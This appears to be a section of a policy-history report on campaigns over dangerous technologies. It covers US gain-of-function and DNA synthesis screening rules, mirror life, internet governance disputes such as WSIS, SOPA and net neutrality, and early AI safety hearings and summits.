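In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Defenders of such "gain-of-function" research say it shows which natural strains to watch and helps with vaccines. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape and start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work in January 2012 in response to the criticism and resumed it a year later.

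In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists and public health experts who had met in Massachusetts, published a statement calling on researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been objectively assessed. The group also suggested "a modern version of the Asilomar process" as a starting point for rules.

The White House granted both requests in October. It paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked a federal advisory board and the National Academies to lead a review. The pause stopped 21 projects, although NIH later allowed ten of them to continue.

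Accidents explain much of the timing. In June 2014 a government laboratory potentially exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, and in early July staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The White House mentioned recent safety incidents when it announced the pause. Similar criticism in 2012 and 2013 had led to a voluntary halt by researchers and federal policies for reviewing risky projects, but not to a funding pause like this one. But neither 2014 accident involved an enhanced virus, and the government could have responded by only tightening laboratory safety. The campaign probably explains why it also stopped funding for a particular kind of experiment.

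As in Cambridge in 1976, the disputed work was on hold during the deliberations, but the review ended differently. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lifted the pause and introduced a framework that had a panel of officials review risky proposals before HHS funded them. The panel met in private, and in 2019 the journal *Science* revealed that it had approved two influenza projects of the kind the pause had covered. The Cambridge Working Group had asked for the work to be curtailed until its risks were assessed, so the assessment ended the curtailment. The group's statement gave little guidance on which experiments should remain off limits afterwards.

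Covid-19 drew far more attention to gain-of-function research, because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its origin remains disputed. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader oversight policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered that the policy be replaced and that federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research stop in the meantime. At the signing, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that such research might cause a pandemic through an accidental leak.

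NIH told researchers in June 2025 how it would terminate or suspend projects, but the new policy was late. By September, Reason (2025) was reporting that the order's deadlines had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. The administration released the policy on 28 July 2026, and NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

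The prohibition covers federal support for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as increasing its transmissibility or undermining vaccines, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. The seven effects had appeared in almost the same words in a 2012 federal policy, where they triggered a review instead of a ban. Government advisers had developed the definition over many years, so officials already had it when the pandemic and an election created an opportunity, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would suggest. The Cambridge Working Group can therefore claim little credit for the wording.

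The pandemic and the election probably explain most of the shift from review to prohibition. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), several infectious disease experts said the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology gave a similar warning. The 2014 statement had called for a careful comparison of risks and benefits, and a funding ban goes further.

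In December 2026 the policy is still a funding condition. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports new reporting duties for investigators, so the policy may affect some privately funded work, but no general law prohibits the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the only federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties covers a specific list of agents and toxins, and that the new policy does not apply to purely computational research unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The executive branch made every major policy change from 2014 to 2026, and a future president could reverse the latest one just as quickly.

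### Gene synthesis screening

Many companies make DNA to order, which saves researchers a great deal of work but could also help someone rebuild a dangerous virus. Screening means comparing each ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces its history from 2002, when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

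In June 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* showed how loose the checks on DNA orders were by ordering a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common safety practices and to influence regulation before a disaster produced a bad law. They had in mind a 2004 smallpox law worded so broadly that a company might commit a serious crime by filling an innocent order.

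In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and said that federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that complied. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to create a regulator. HHS published a draft for comment in 2009. Commenters persuaded it to drop a minimum length for the sequences that companies should screen. They did not persuade it to cover the short single strands of DNA that made up much of the market, because HHS thought these were harder to misuse and harder to screen.

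Most large companies followed the 2010 guidance, but compliance did not guarantee that screening worked. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's consortium called the test misleading because the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories that companies would have reason to trust.

The first funding condition on synthesis screening came from a policy on AI. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 told the White House science office to write a screening framework, and told funding agencies to make their grantees buy synthetic nucleic acids from companies that followed it. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out the details in April 2024, more than 17 years after the advisory board's recommendation. The requirement was due to take effect on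 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, Trump's order on biological research told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who no longer knew which guidelines applied.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026 and is stricter than the framework it replaced. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation that campaigns for screening, sets out how it will work:

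1. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
2. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
3. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers, and laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse jobs that the software has not cleared.
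4. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that many DNA printers already in use fall outside the rules.

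The biggest gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. In July 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the White House, in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, to work with Congress on extending screening beyond federal grantees. The November policy encourages suppliers to screen every order but does not require it.

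The campaign has therefore turned to Congress with a precise substantive demand. In June 2026 an open letter called on legislators to make screening mandatory. The NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers, stressed in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that DNA companies had signed too. Companies that already screen pay for it and lose some sales to cheaper rivals that don't, so a rule for everyone would help them. The rule might also burden small competitors, which is why Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn of regulatory capture in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

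Congress has not enacted this demand, although so much industry support should make it easier to win than most. Three bills show how far it has got.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 (Senators Cotton and Klobuchar, January 2026) | Require the Commerce Department to regulate every seller of synthetic DNA | Has not passed the Senate |
| H.R. 10197 (August 2026) | Improve the security of DNA synthesis across the whole market | In a House committee |
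| H.R. 3029 (April 2025) | Support voluntary screening standards | Passed the House on 21 July 2026 |

The House passed the mildest bill seven weeks after the open letter asked for mandatory measures. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* recommends the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for action early in the next one.

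California moved faster, and its governor signed Assembly Bill 1864 on 30 September 2026, giving the campaign a binding rule in one state. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) explained in June that the bill barred manufacturers from making or selling DNA printers in the state unless they followed the federal framework of September 2024. California was preparing to enforce standards that the federal government had already decided to replace. An earlier attempt in Maryland had failed in 2021, when a local technology industry group argued that the matter needed federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws.

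The European Union may be the first large market with a general rule. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, although Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that ministers held only their first debate on it in June 2026.

### What moved screening policy

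Mehta and Hopkins use Kingdon's three streams to explain the progress on screening. Laboratory demonstrations, Covid-19 and AI made the problem more visible, companies and officials had worked out solutions, and both political parties saw a national security interest. As evidence they count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. But the 18 are mostly reports, letters, strategies and bills, so the count is better evidence of attention than of policy. Only the 2024 framework set out a duty for buyers of DNA, and the executive order of May 2025, also among the 18, stopped it.

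The pandemic's role is unclear. The White House science office began reviewing the 2010 guidance in 2018, but the work lapsed until HHS restarted it in August 2020. Covid-19 may have revived the effort, but the revision produced more voluntary guidance, and the funding condition came only with the order on AI. The change of president in 2025 then delayed the campaign by about 18 months without changing the direction of policy, since the Trump administration returned to the same basic design with stronger enforcement.

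Campaigners and advisers probably contributed most by keeping alive the idea of linking screening to federal funding. The 2006 advisory board proposed it, and a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, argued that federal grantees bought enough DNA for this to work. Neither proposal led to quick action, but two administrations that agreed on little else adopted the idea once they wanted a policy. The advocates had less success with Congress, which must legislate before screening can cover everyone.

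Some campaigns now define success by what companies do, rather than by hearings or open letters. In Monrad and colleagues (2026), *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### Mirror life

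In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and few natural predators could control them. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the scientists thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away. Some of them had worked towards making mirror cells.

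"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (*Science*, 2024) made a substantive demand from the start. It argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. It also called for wider discussion, and conferences followed in 2025, but it had already stated the outcome it wanted. It did not oppose useful work on individual mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting drugs.

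The demand that no one create mirror bacteria should be easy to grant, since no company sells them and no army depends on them. It is also much narrower than a call to restrict synthetic biology. However, no government appears to have passed a law specifically against creating mirror organisms, so for now restraint depends on the choices of scientists and funders, as it did with recombinant DNA in 1974.

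## Case histories from internet governance

As with mirror life, the people who built the internet set many of its rules themselves, and governments and campaigners have argued for decades about who else should have a say. At a United Nations summit, civil society groups won a lasting place in discussions of how the internet should work. Opponents of two copyright bills wanted Congress to drop them. Supporters of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, used a public consultation to press for a binding rule.

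### The World Summit and the search for a seat

The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Its main purpose was to spread the benefits of the internet to poorer countries, but governments ended up arguing about who controlled the internet's core. A Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. At the time it worked under contract to the American government, which had to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .br. Brazil, China and many other governments objected to one country having this power.

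Governments could not settle the dispute in Geneva, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. Its 40 members, from governments, companies and civil society, took part as equals, which was unusual at the UN. In Tunis, governments then agreed on a compromise. They asked the Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum that would be open to everyone, have "no oversight function" and have no power to make binding decisions. They also promised "enhanced cooperation" that would let governments deal with international internet policy "on an equal footing". The United States kept its role in ICANN.

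Civil society groups had asked for much more than a forum. Dany (2012), in *Ambivalenzen der Partizipation*, compared 50 official summit documents with 150 from NGOs to see which NGO demands survived. Conditions at the summit favoured NGOs, which had their own secretariat, extra speaking time and expertise that many diplomats lacked. Yet none of their central or most far-reaching demands reached the final texts.

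Most demands disappeared late in the negotiations. In 2003, for example, Brazil proposed recognising a right to communicate, which many of the groups wanted. The drafters put it in square brackets to show that it was not yet agreed, then dropped it from the next version. The final declaration did include the campaigners' reason for wanting the right, in a sentence they had written describing communication as "a fundamental social process". Another draft would have required indigenous peoples' permission before anyone displayed their traditional knowledge. Three weeks later, the drafters replaced this requirement with a promise to cooperate with them.

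Dany blames the informality of the NGOs' access. Diplomats had given them more access to working groups than the rules required, so they could also take it away when the talks reached the hard questions. Just before the Geneva summit, the NGOs withdrew their support and published their own declaration, but by then it was too late to change the official one.

The groups did get the participation they wanted in internet governance, with seats in both the working group and the Forum. Dany argues that this success pushed aside more concrete demands, such as top-level domains in non-Latin scripts and closer scrutiny of ICANN. A small circle of experienced, mostly Western experts took the important positions. The working group's chairman asked members to speak as "I" instead of "we", and some stopped thinking of themselves as representing anyone.

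This is close to co-optation, although no group seems to have lost its independence. Dany's evidence that the demands failed is stronger than her evidence that participation weakened them, because there was no similar summit with less access for comparison. Groups without access might have done no better. One of the neglected demands also succeeded elsewhere when ICANN began adding top-level domains in Arabic, Cyrillic and other scripts in 2010, without a UN decision requiring it.

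### Why enhanced cooperation stalled

The Tunis compromise worked because governments could read "enhanced cooperation" differently. Some expected a new body in which governments would make internet policy together, while others thought existing organisations only had to work together more closely. The European Commission (2006) counted both parts of the compromise as successes for the European Union, which had suggested the Forum and wanted governments to deal with broad policy but not daily operations.

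The process of "enhanced cooperation" promised in Tunis was supposed to start by the end of March 2006. Seven years later, a UN working group began discussing what it should be, and in 2014 the group ended its work without agreeing on recommendations. A second group, with 22 governments and 20 other members, met five times between September 2016 and January 2018. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) describes a similar failure, with members still disagreeing about the nature, objectives and scope of enhanced cooperation and about whether it needed a new institution. Hill (2018), a critic of how the talks went, also traces the trouble to the lack of any clear agreement in Tunis on how to carry out the promise.

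The vague wording let everyone sign in 2005, but it gave later negotiators nothing to enforce. Governments that liked the existing arrangements for the internet could reject each proposal for a new body, because the working group needed consensus. The mandate on autonomous weapons that governments adopted in November 2026 has a similar weakness in its wording, since it leaves open the legal form of the result.

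Meanwhile, the United States gave up the oversight of ICANN that had started the argument. In March 2014 it announced that it would end its contract with ICANN, provided that no government-led organisation took its place, and the contract expired in October 2016. ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, users and governments took over. Governments that had objected to American control got part of what they wanted, but not the equal role in policymaking they had been promised at Tunis. ICANN also remained a Californian organisation under American law.

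### What the Forum changed

The Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006. Its defenders say that it influences decisions made elsewhere. *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the British government, makes the fullest case for this. It draws on interviews with 48 people with long experience of the Forum and a software search of more than 1,500 of the Forum's documents.

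One of Caeiro and colleagues' main examples is internet exchange points, where local networks connect directly so that traffic between neighbours need not travel through another continent. Africa had barely 12 in 2007 and 53 in 2023. They credit the Forum with helping to spread expertise, raise money and build local cooperation. They also link it to special licences for community-run networks in Argentina, Bolivia and Mexico, and argue that years of discussion there softened positions on American control of ICANN and so prepared the way for the handover.

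Internet use in Africa was growing quickly at the time, and other organisations were also paying for exchange points and training their operators. Without a comparison, it is hard to say how many of the 41 additional exchanges depended on the Forum. The handover of ICANN has even more obvious rival explanations. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013 made the American role much harder to defend, and Washington had said as early as 1998 that it intended to leave the job to the private sector.

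The interviews are even weaker evidence. The 48 interviewees gave an average score of 4.9 out of 5 when asked whether they supported renewing the Forum, which is unsurprising because they had chosen to keep attending. Internet Society's *Shaping the Future of the Internet* has a similar problem. Its evidence that national and regional versions of the Forum have influenced legislation comes from 52 applications for sponsorship, and applicants had good reason to describe their last event as influential.

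The more modest claim, that the Forum spreads technical knowledge among people who then use it in their own countries, is plausible. A regulator in a small country can meet experts there whom it could not afford to hire. Caeiro and colleagues also think that people speak more frankly because they have no text to negotiate. If they are right, giving the Forum power to make decisions might make its discussions less frank and less useful.

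### NETmundial and the twenty-year review

NETmundial, a meeting held in São Paulo in April 2014, was intended to give participants of all kinds a text to negotiate. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications American intelligence had monitored, called the meeting after the Snowden disclosures, and ICANN helped to organise it. More than 1,200 people from 97 countries attended. Governments, companies, civil society and technical experts each had their own microphone and took turns commenting on a draft.

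In two days, the participants at NETmundial produced a statement of principles and a plan for further work. This was quick by UN standards, but the statement was not binding. Russia, India and Cuba did not support it, and its language on surveillance disappointed many civil society groups. The participants left net neutrality for later discussion. On the opening day, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, signed a law, the Marco Civil, that made net neutrality binding on providers in Brazil. Officials had developed the bill through an online public consultation, and it had sat in Congress for years until the Snowden scandal persuaded Rousseff to push it through. Brazilian campaigners therefore won a net neutrality rule from their own legislature, while their allies at NETmundial could not get it accepted even as a principle.

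The UN reviewed the summit's results again in December 2025. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, developing countries complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made the decisions that affected them. Negotiators argued about whether to give the Forum a segment for governments. They settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else could also take part.

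On 17 December the UN General Assembly adopted the result, its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). The document made the Forum permanent, with a continuing secretariat, and asked the Secretary-General to propose a stable way of funding it. Governments had previously had to renew the Forum's mandate, in 2010 and 2015. The text on enhanced cooperation only mentioned the failed working group and repeated the Tunis commitment. A commentary on CircleID noted with relief that nobody asked for a vote, though several governments voiced objections. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* called the decision on the Forum "a significant victory".

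Campaigners asked for a place in internet governance, and governments gave them a permanent one in the Internet Governance Forum, which still cannot make decisions and has produced no binding rules. Governments negotiated the Tunis text by consensus, so those content with existing arrangements could block a stronger body. The permanent mandate matters more than a single hearing because opponents can no longer end the Forum just by refusing to renew it, but its supporters still have to take its ideas to bodies that can act on them.

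### SOPA and PIPA: a campaign to stop two bills

In 2011 members of Congress introduced two similar bills against online piracy, the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate in May and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House in October. Both would have given the authorities and copyright owners new ways to act against websites, and SOPA could have forced search engines to remove links. Film and music companies strongly supported the bills. Internet companies, civil liberties groups and many engineers opposed them.

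The opponents' demand, that Congress drop both bills, was easy to state. On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest message for 24 hours, Reddit shut down for part of the day, and Google protested on its home page. Ars Technica (2012) reported that Wikipedia's message reached 162 million people and that more than 8 million of its American readers looked up how to contact their members of Congress. Google's petition collected 7 million signatures.

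Some other figures from the protest are less certain. SOPA Strike's *SOPA Timeline*, published by the organisers, counts 115,000 participating sites, 50,000 of which went fully or partly dark. An academic study puts the number that shut down at roughly 7,000. The organisers' total includes tens of thousands of small blogs on one platform, and some participants only displayed a ribbon.

Two counts show how members of Congress responded. ProPublica, a news organisation, tracked their positions. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the bills, published ProPublica's figures for the days just before and after the protest. Matter and Stutzer collected public statements by 534 members and recorded each member's last position in each period (*Does Public Attention Reduce the Influence of Interest Groups?*, 2016).

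| Source | For, before | Against, before | For, after | Against, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's count | 80 | 31 | 65 | 101 |
| Matter and Stutzer | 69 | 48 | 3 | 205 |

The second row overstates the collapse of support. Its "after" columns include only members who spoke again, and 283 made no public statement in that period. Of the 69 earlier supporters, 21 came out against the bills, while most of the others seem to have kept quiet. Their silence was enough for the campaign, since a bill needs members willing to vote for it in public. On 20 January the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, called off the PIPA vote planned for the 24th, and SOPA's sponsor postponed work on his bill; neither bill was revived.

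### Did existing policy and large companies win it?

Unlike most campaigns on dangerous technologies, this one had the advantages of defending existing law and being backed by some of the richest companies in the world. Opponents of a bill usually win even without such backing.

PIPA, however, had advanced further than most bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it without opposition, it had about 40 co-sponsors, and Reid had scheduled it for the floor, so the general failure rate of bills is a poor guide to its chances. But the bills were in trouble before Wikipedia's blackout. On 14 January the Obama administration published its objections. Six Republican senators had already asked Reid to cancel the vote, and House leaders had promised not to bring SOPA to the floor without a consensus.

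The blackout probably turned a delay into a defeat. ProPublica counted at least 70 more members who declared strong opposition that day, and another 41 who criticised the bills as written but might have accepted an amended version. Without the protest, sponsors could have offered those 41 some changes and tried again that spring. Afterwards, few politicians wanted their names on any version.

Money does not explain the sudden change, since the copyright and technology industries each gave members of Congress about a million dollars a month. Before the blackout, a member who had received about $30,000 more from the copyright industry than from the technology industry was about 6 percentage points more likely to support the bills publicly. But the donations may not have caused that support, because companies also give to politicians who already agree with them.

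After the blackout the link between donations and legislators' positions almost disappeared, partly because hardly anyone still spoke in favour of the bills. But 205 members spoke against them, and donations no longer predicted who did so either. Matter and Stutzer conclude that legislators listen to donors on issues that voters ignore and to voters once an issue becomes prominent. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, found a similar pattern in 666 House votes between 2005 and 2018. Representatives were more likely to side with donors against their constituents when events such as natural disasters distracted the news media.

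Large internet companies therefore mattered more for their audiences than for their donations. Google could show its objection to almost everyone in the country at no cost. Wikipedia, a charity, did at least as much, and its readers had to look at the protest because they could not use the site. Few campaigns can shut down a service that so many people use.

A protest five years later shows that these advantages do not guarantee success. On 12 July 2017 Google, Facebook, Netflix, Reddit and many others joined a day of action to keep the American net neutrality rules. They were again defending existing policy and had enormous audiences, but the rules were gone by the following summer. The companies did less this time, mostly displaying banners and messages instead of closing their sites. The decision also belonged to five appointed officials, three of whom had little to fear from angry voters.

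Defeating SOPA and PIPA required no new rule. Reid, the House leaders, the president, or enough senators to block a vote could each have stopped the legislation. The victory has lasted, but opponents of blocking orders have had to keep watching for new proposals. In January 2025 Representative Zoe Lofgren, one of SOPA's leading critics, introduced a narrower bill that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites.

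### Net neutrality: the 2014 consultation

The dispute over net neutrality depended on how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband. American law lets the FCC regulate a "telecommunications service", such as the telephone network, much more strictly than an "information service", and the FCC had classified broadband as an information service. In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's net neutrality rules because they treated broadband companies as if they provided a telecommunications service.

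The FCC has five members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party, and the president chooses the chair. In May 2014 its Democratic chairman, Tom Wheeler, proposed rules that would have allowed "commercially reasonable" deals between internet providers and websites. Critics said this would create fast lanes for companies that paid. Campaigners wanted the FCC to move broadband into the stricter category and to ban providers from blocking traffic, slowing it down or charging for priority. This was a demand for a specific rule, but anyone could make it through the agency's open comment process.

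Nearly 4 million comments on net neutrality arrived by September, many of them after the comedian John Oliver urged viewers to write in. The Sunlight Foundation, an organisation that promoted open government, examined about 800,000 comments from the first round and found that fewer than 1% clearly opposed net neutrality. Well over half of those it examined came from letter-writing campaigns. In the second round, a group opposed to net neutrality organised hundreds of thousands of comments, so the balance of opinion looked quite different.

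In February 2015 the FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to adopt almost exactly what the campaigners wanted. The same majority had put forward the weaker proposal nine months earlier, so a change of party cannot explain the shift. The flood of comments is a reasonable explanation, but President Obama had also publicly urged the FCC in November to adopt the stricter category, and internet companies were lobbying for strong rules. Obama may himself have been responding to the campaign, in which case it worked partly through him.

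In their 2014 proposal, the commissioners had also asked for views on the stricter category, so commenters were supporting an option already raised. The comments probably helped a sympathetic majority choose the stronger of two policies it was willing to consider.

### The 2017 consultation and 18 million fake comments

After Donald Trump became president, Republican chairman Ajit Pai announced in April 2017 that he wanted to undo the 2015 rule. The new docket received more than 22 million comments. Four years later, the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021).

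| Source of the fake comments | Approximate number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign that the broadband industry funded | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One college student in California | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Other fake comments | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The two large frauds worked differently. Broadband companies paid firms more than $4 million to find supporters of repeal, and these firms impersonated millions of Americans, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). The firms also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The student, whose total appears in The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, used software to submit comments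 under invented names.

Without the fake comments, about 4 million remain, close to the number in 2014. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford University, looked at about 800,000 that people appeared to have written themselves and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. Commenters are not a representative sample, but polls at the time also showed clear majorities for keeping the rules.

In December 2017 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules by 3 votes to 2, the same margin by which it had adopted them in 2015, but with the parties reversed. Chairman Ajit Pai had said from the start that the quality of arguments would count for more than the number of comments, so no number of comments, real or fake, could stop him. The fake comments probably did not change the decision, since the majority had made its intention clear before the docket opened, but they made it easier for officials to dismiss the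 genuine ones.

Detailed comments had a little more effect, through the courts. Santa Clara County in California had warned the FCC that emergency services depended on reliable broadband. In 2018 Verizon slowed the data connection of the county's firefighters while they helped fight a large wildfire. An appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules in 2019, but ordered the agency to reconsider the effects on public safety, partly because it had failed to answer this kind of concern. The FCC did so in 2020 and kept the repeal.

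Campaigners also tried Congress. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 for a resolution to overturn the repeal of the net neutrality rules, with three Republicans joining the Democrats. The Republican leaders of the House never brought the resolution to a vote, and Trump could have vetoed it anyway.

### What party control changed

Every major vote on the rules at the FCC since 2015 has followed party lines.

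| Date | Majority | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2015 | Democrats, 3 to 2 | Strong rules | An appeals court upheld them in 2016 |
| 14 December 2017 | Republicans, 3 to 2 | Repeal | An appeals court upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 25 April 2024 | Democrats, 3 to 2 | Rules restored | An appeals court struck them down in January 2025 |

A friendly president could not restore the rules without a majority at the FCC. Joe Biden took office in January 2021, but the commission remained split 2 to 2 until the Senate confirmed a third Democrat in September 2023. That delay left little time to restore the rules and defend them in court before the next election.

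The last reversal came on 2 January 2025, when the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is an information service under the law Congress passed in 1996, so the FCC had no power to impose the rules. The 2015 rule and its repeal had both survived in court because judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice the Supreme Court ended in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit's ruling changed more than the earlier reversals because, under its reading, a new Democratic majority at the FCC, however many comments it received, could not restore the rules without an act of Congress.

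Net neutrality campaigners asked for a specific rule and twice won it in full, in binding form. They lost it both times, first to a new majority at the FCC and then to judges. Millions of comments may have strengthened the 2015 rule, but they could not protect it from the next commission. A law would have been much harder to remove, though also harder to win.

California passed a net neutrality law in September 2018, nine months after the federal repeal. It bans internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic or charging for priority, and in some respects goes further than the FCC's 2015 rule. Broadband companies sued, but in 2019 the court that upheld most of the federal repeal also struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws. In 2022 another appeals court let California keep enforcing its law. By arguing that it had no authority over broadband, the FCC had weakened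 its case for stopping states from regulating it.

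## AI safety campaigns for hearings, summits and consultation seats

The Internet Governance Forum is a permanent forum for discussion without decision-making power. Since 2023, AI safety campaigners have gained access to similar forums much faster. In little more than three years, the US Senate, four international summits, the European Commission and the UN Security Council all formally discussed the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. Most of these meetings ended in voluntary promises or no decision. The main exceptions led to a code of practice attached to a European law and a handful of government offices that test AI models.

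### The extinction statement and the Senate

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific demand, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it. None of the three chief executives had signed an open letter two months earlier that called on laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

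Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly to the statement, and about a week later his government announced a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. But Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement, and his government had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. The statement probably influenced the summit's subject more than the decision to hold it.

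On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that an agency should license the most capable AI models. Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the same subcommittee in July. From September to December the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", one of them partly on doomsday scenarios. At the first, he asked the executives, campaigners and union leaders whether government needed a role in regulating AI, and he reported that they all raised their hands.

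The participants who raised their hands had not committed to any specific legislation. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap whose most concrete recommendation was $32 billion a year of public spending on AI outside defence. They left rules on dangerous models to the committees, and Congress had passed none when its term ended in January 2025. The campaign had won extensive attention from the Senate, but the senators mainly used it to agree on a spending proposal.

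In October 2023 President Biden imposed a disclosure rule by ordering developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the order among the results of the movement's "inside game", the work of people in government, think tanks and laboratories. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

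### Four summits

| Summit | What governments agreed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 ("AI Safety Summit") | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | To let governments test new models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 ("AI Seoul Summit") | Statements on safety, innovation and inclusion, and a network of testing institutes | Sixteen companies would publish safety frameworks and halt work on a model if they could not keep its risks within their own limits |
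| Paris, February 2025 ("AI Action Summit") | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, signed by about 60 countries but not by the United States or Britain | Money for public-interest AI projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 ("AI Impact Summit") | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits, endorsed by more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | To share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

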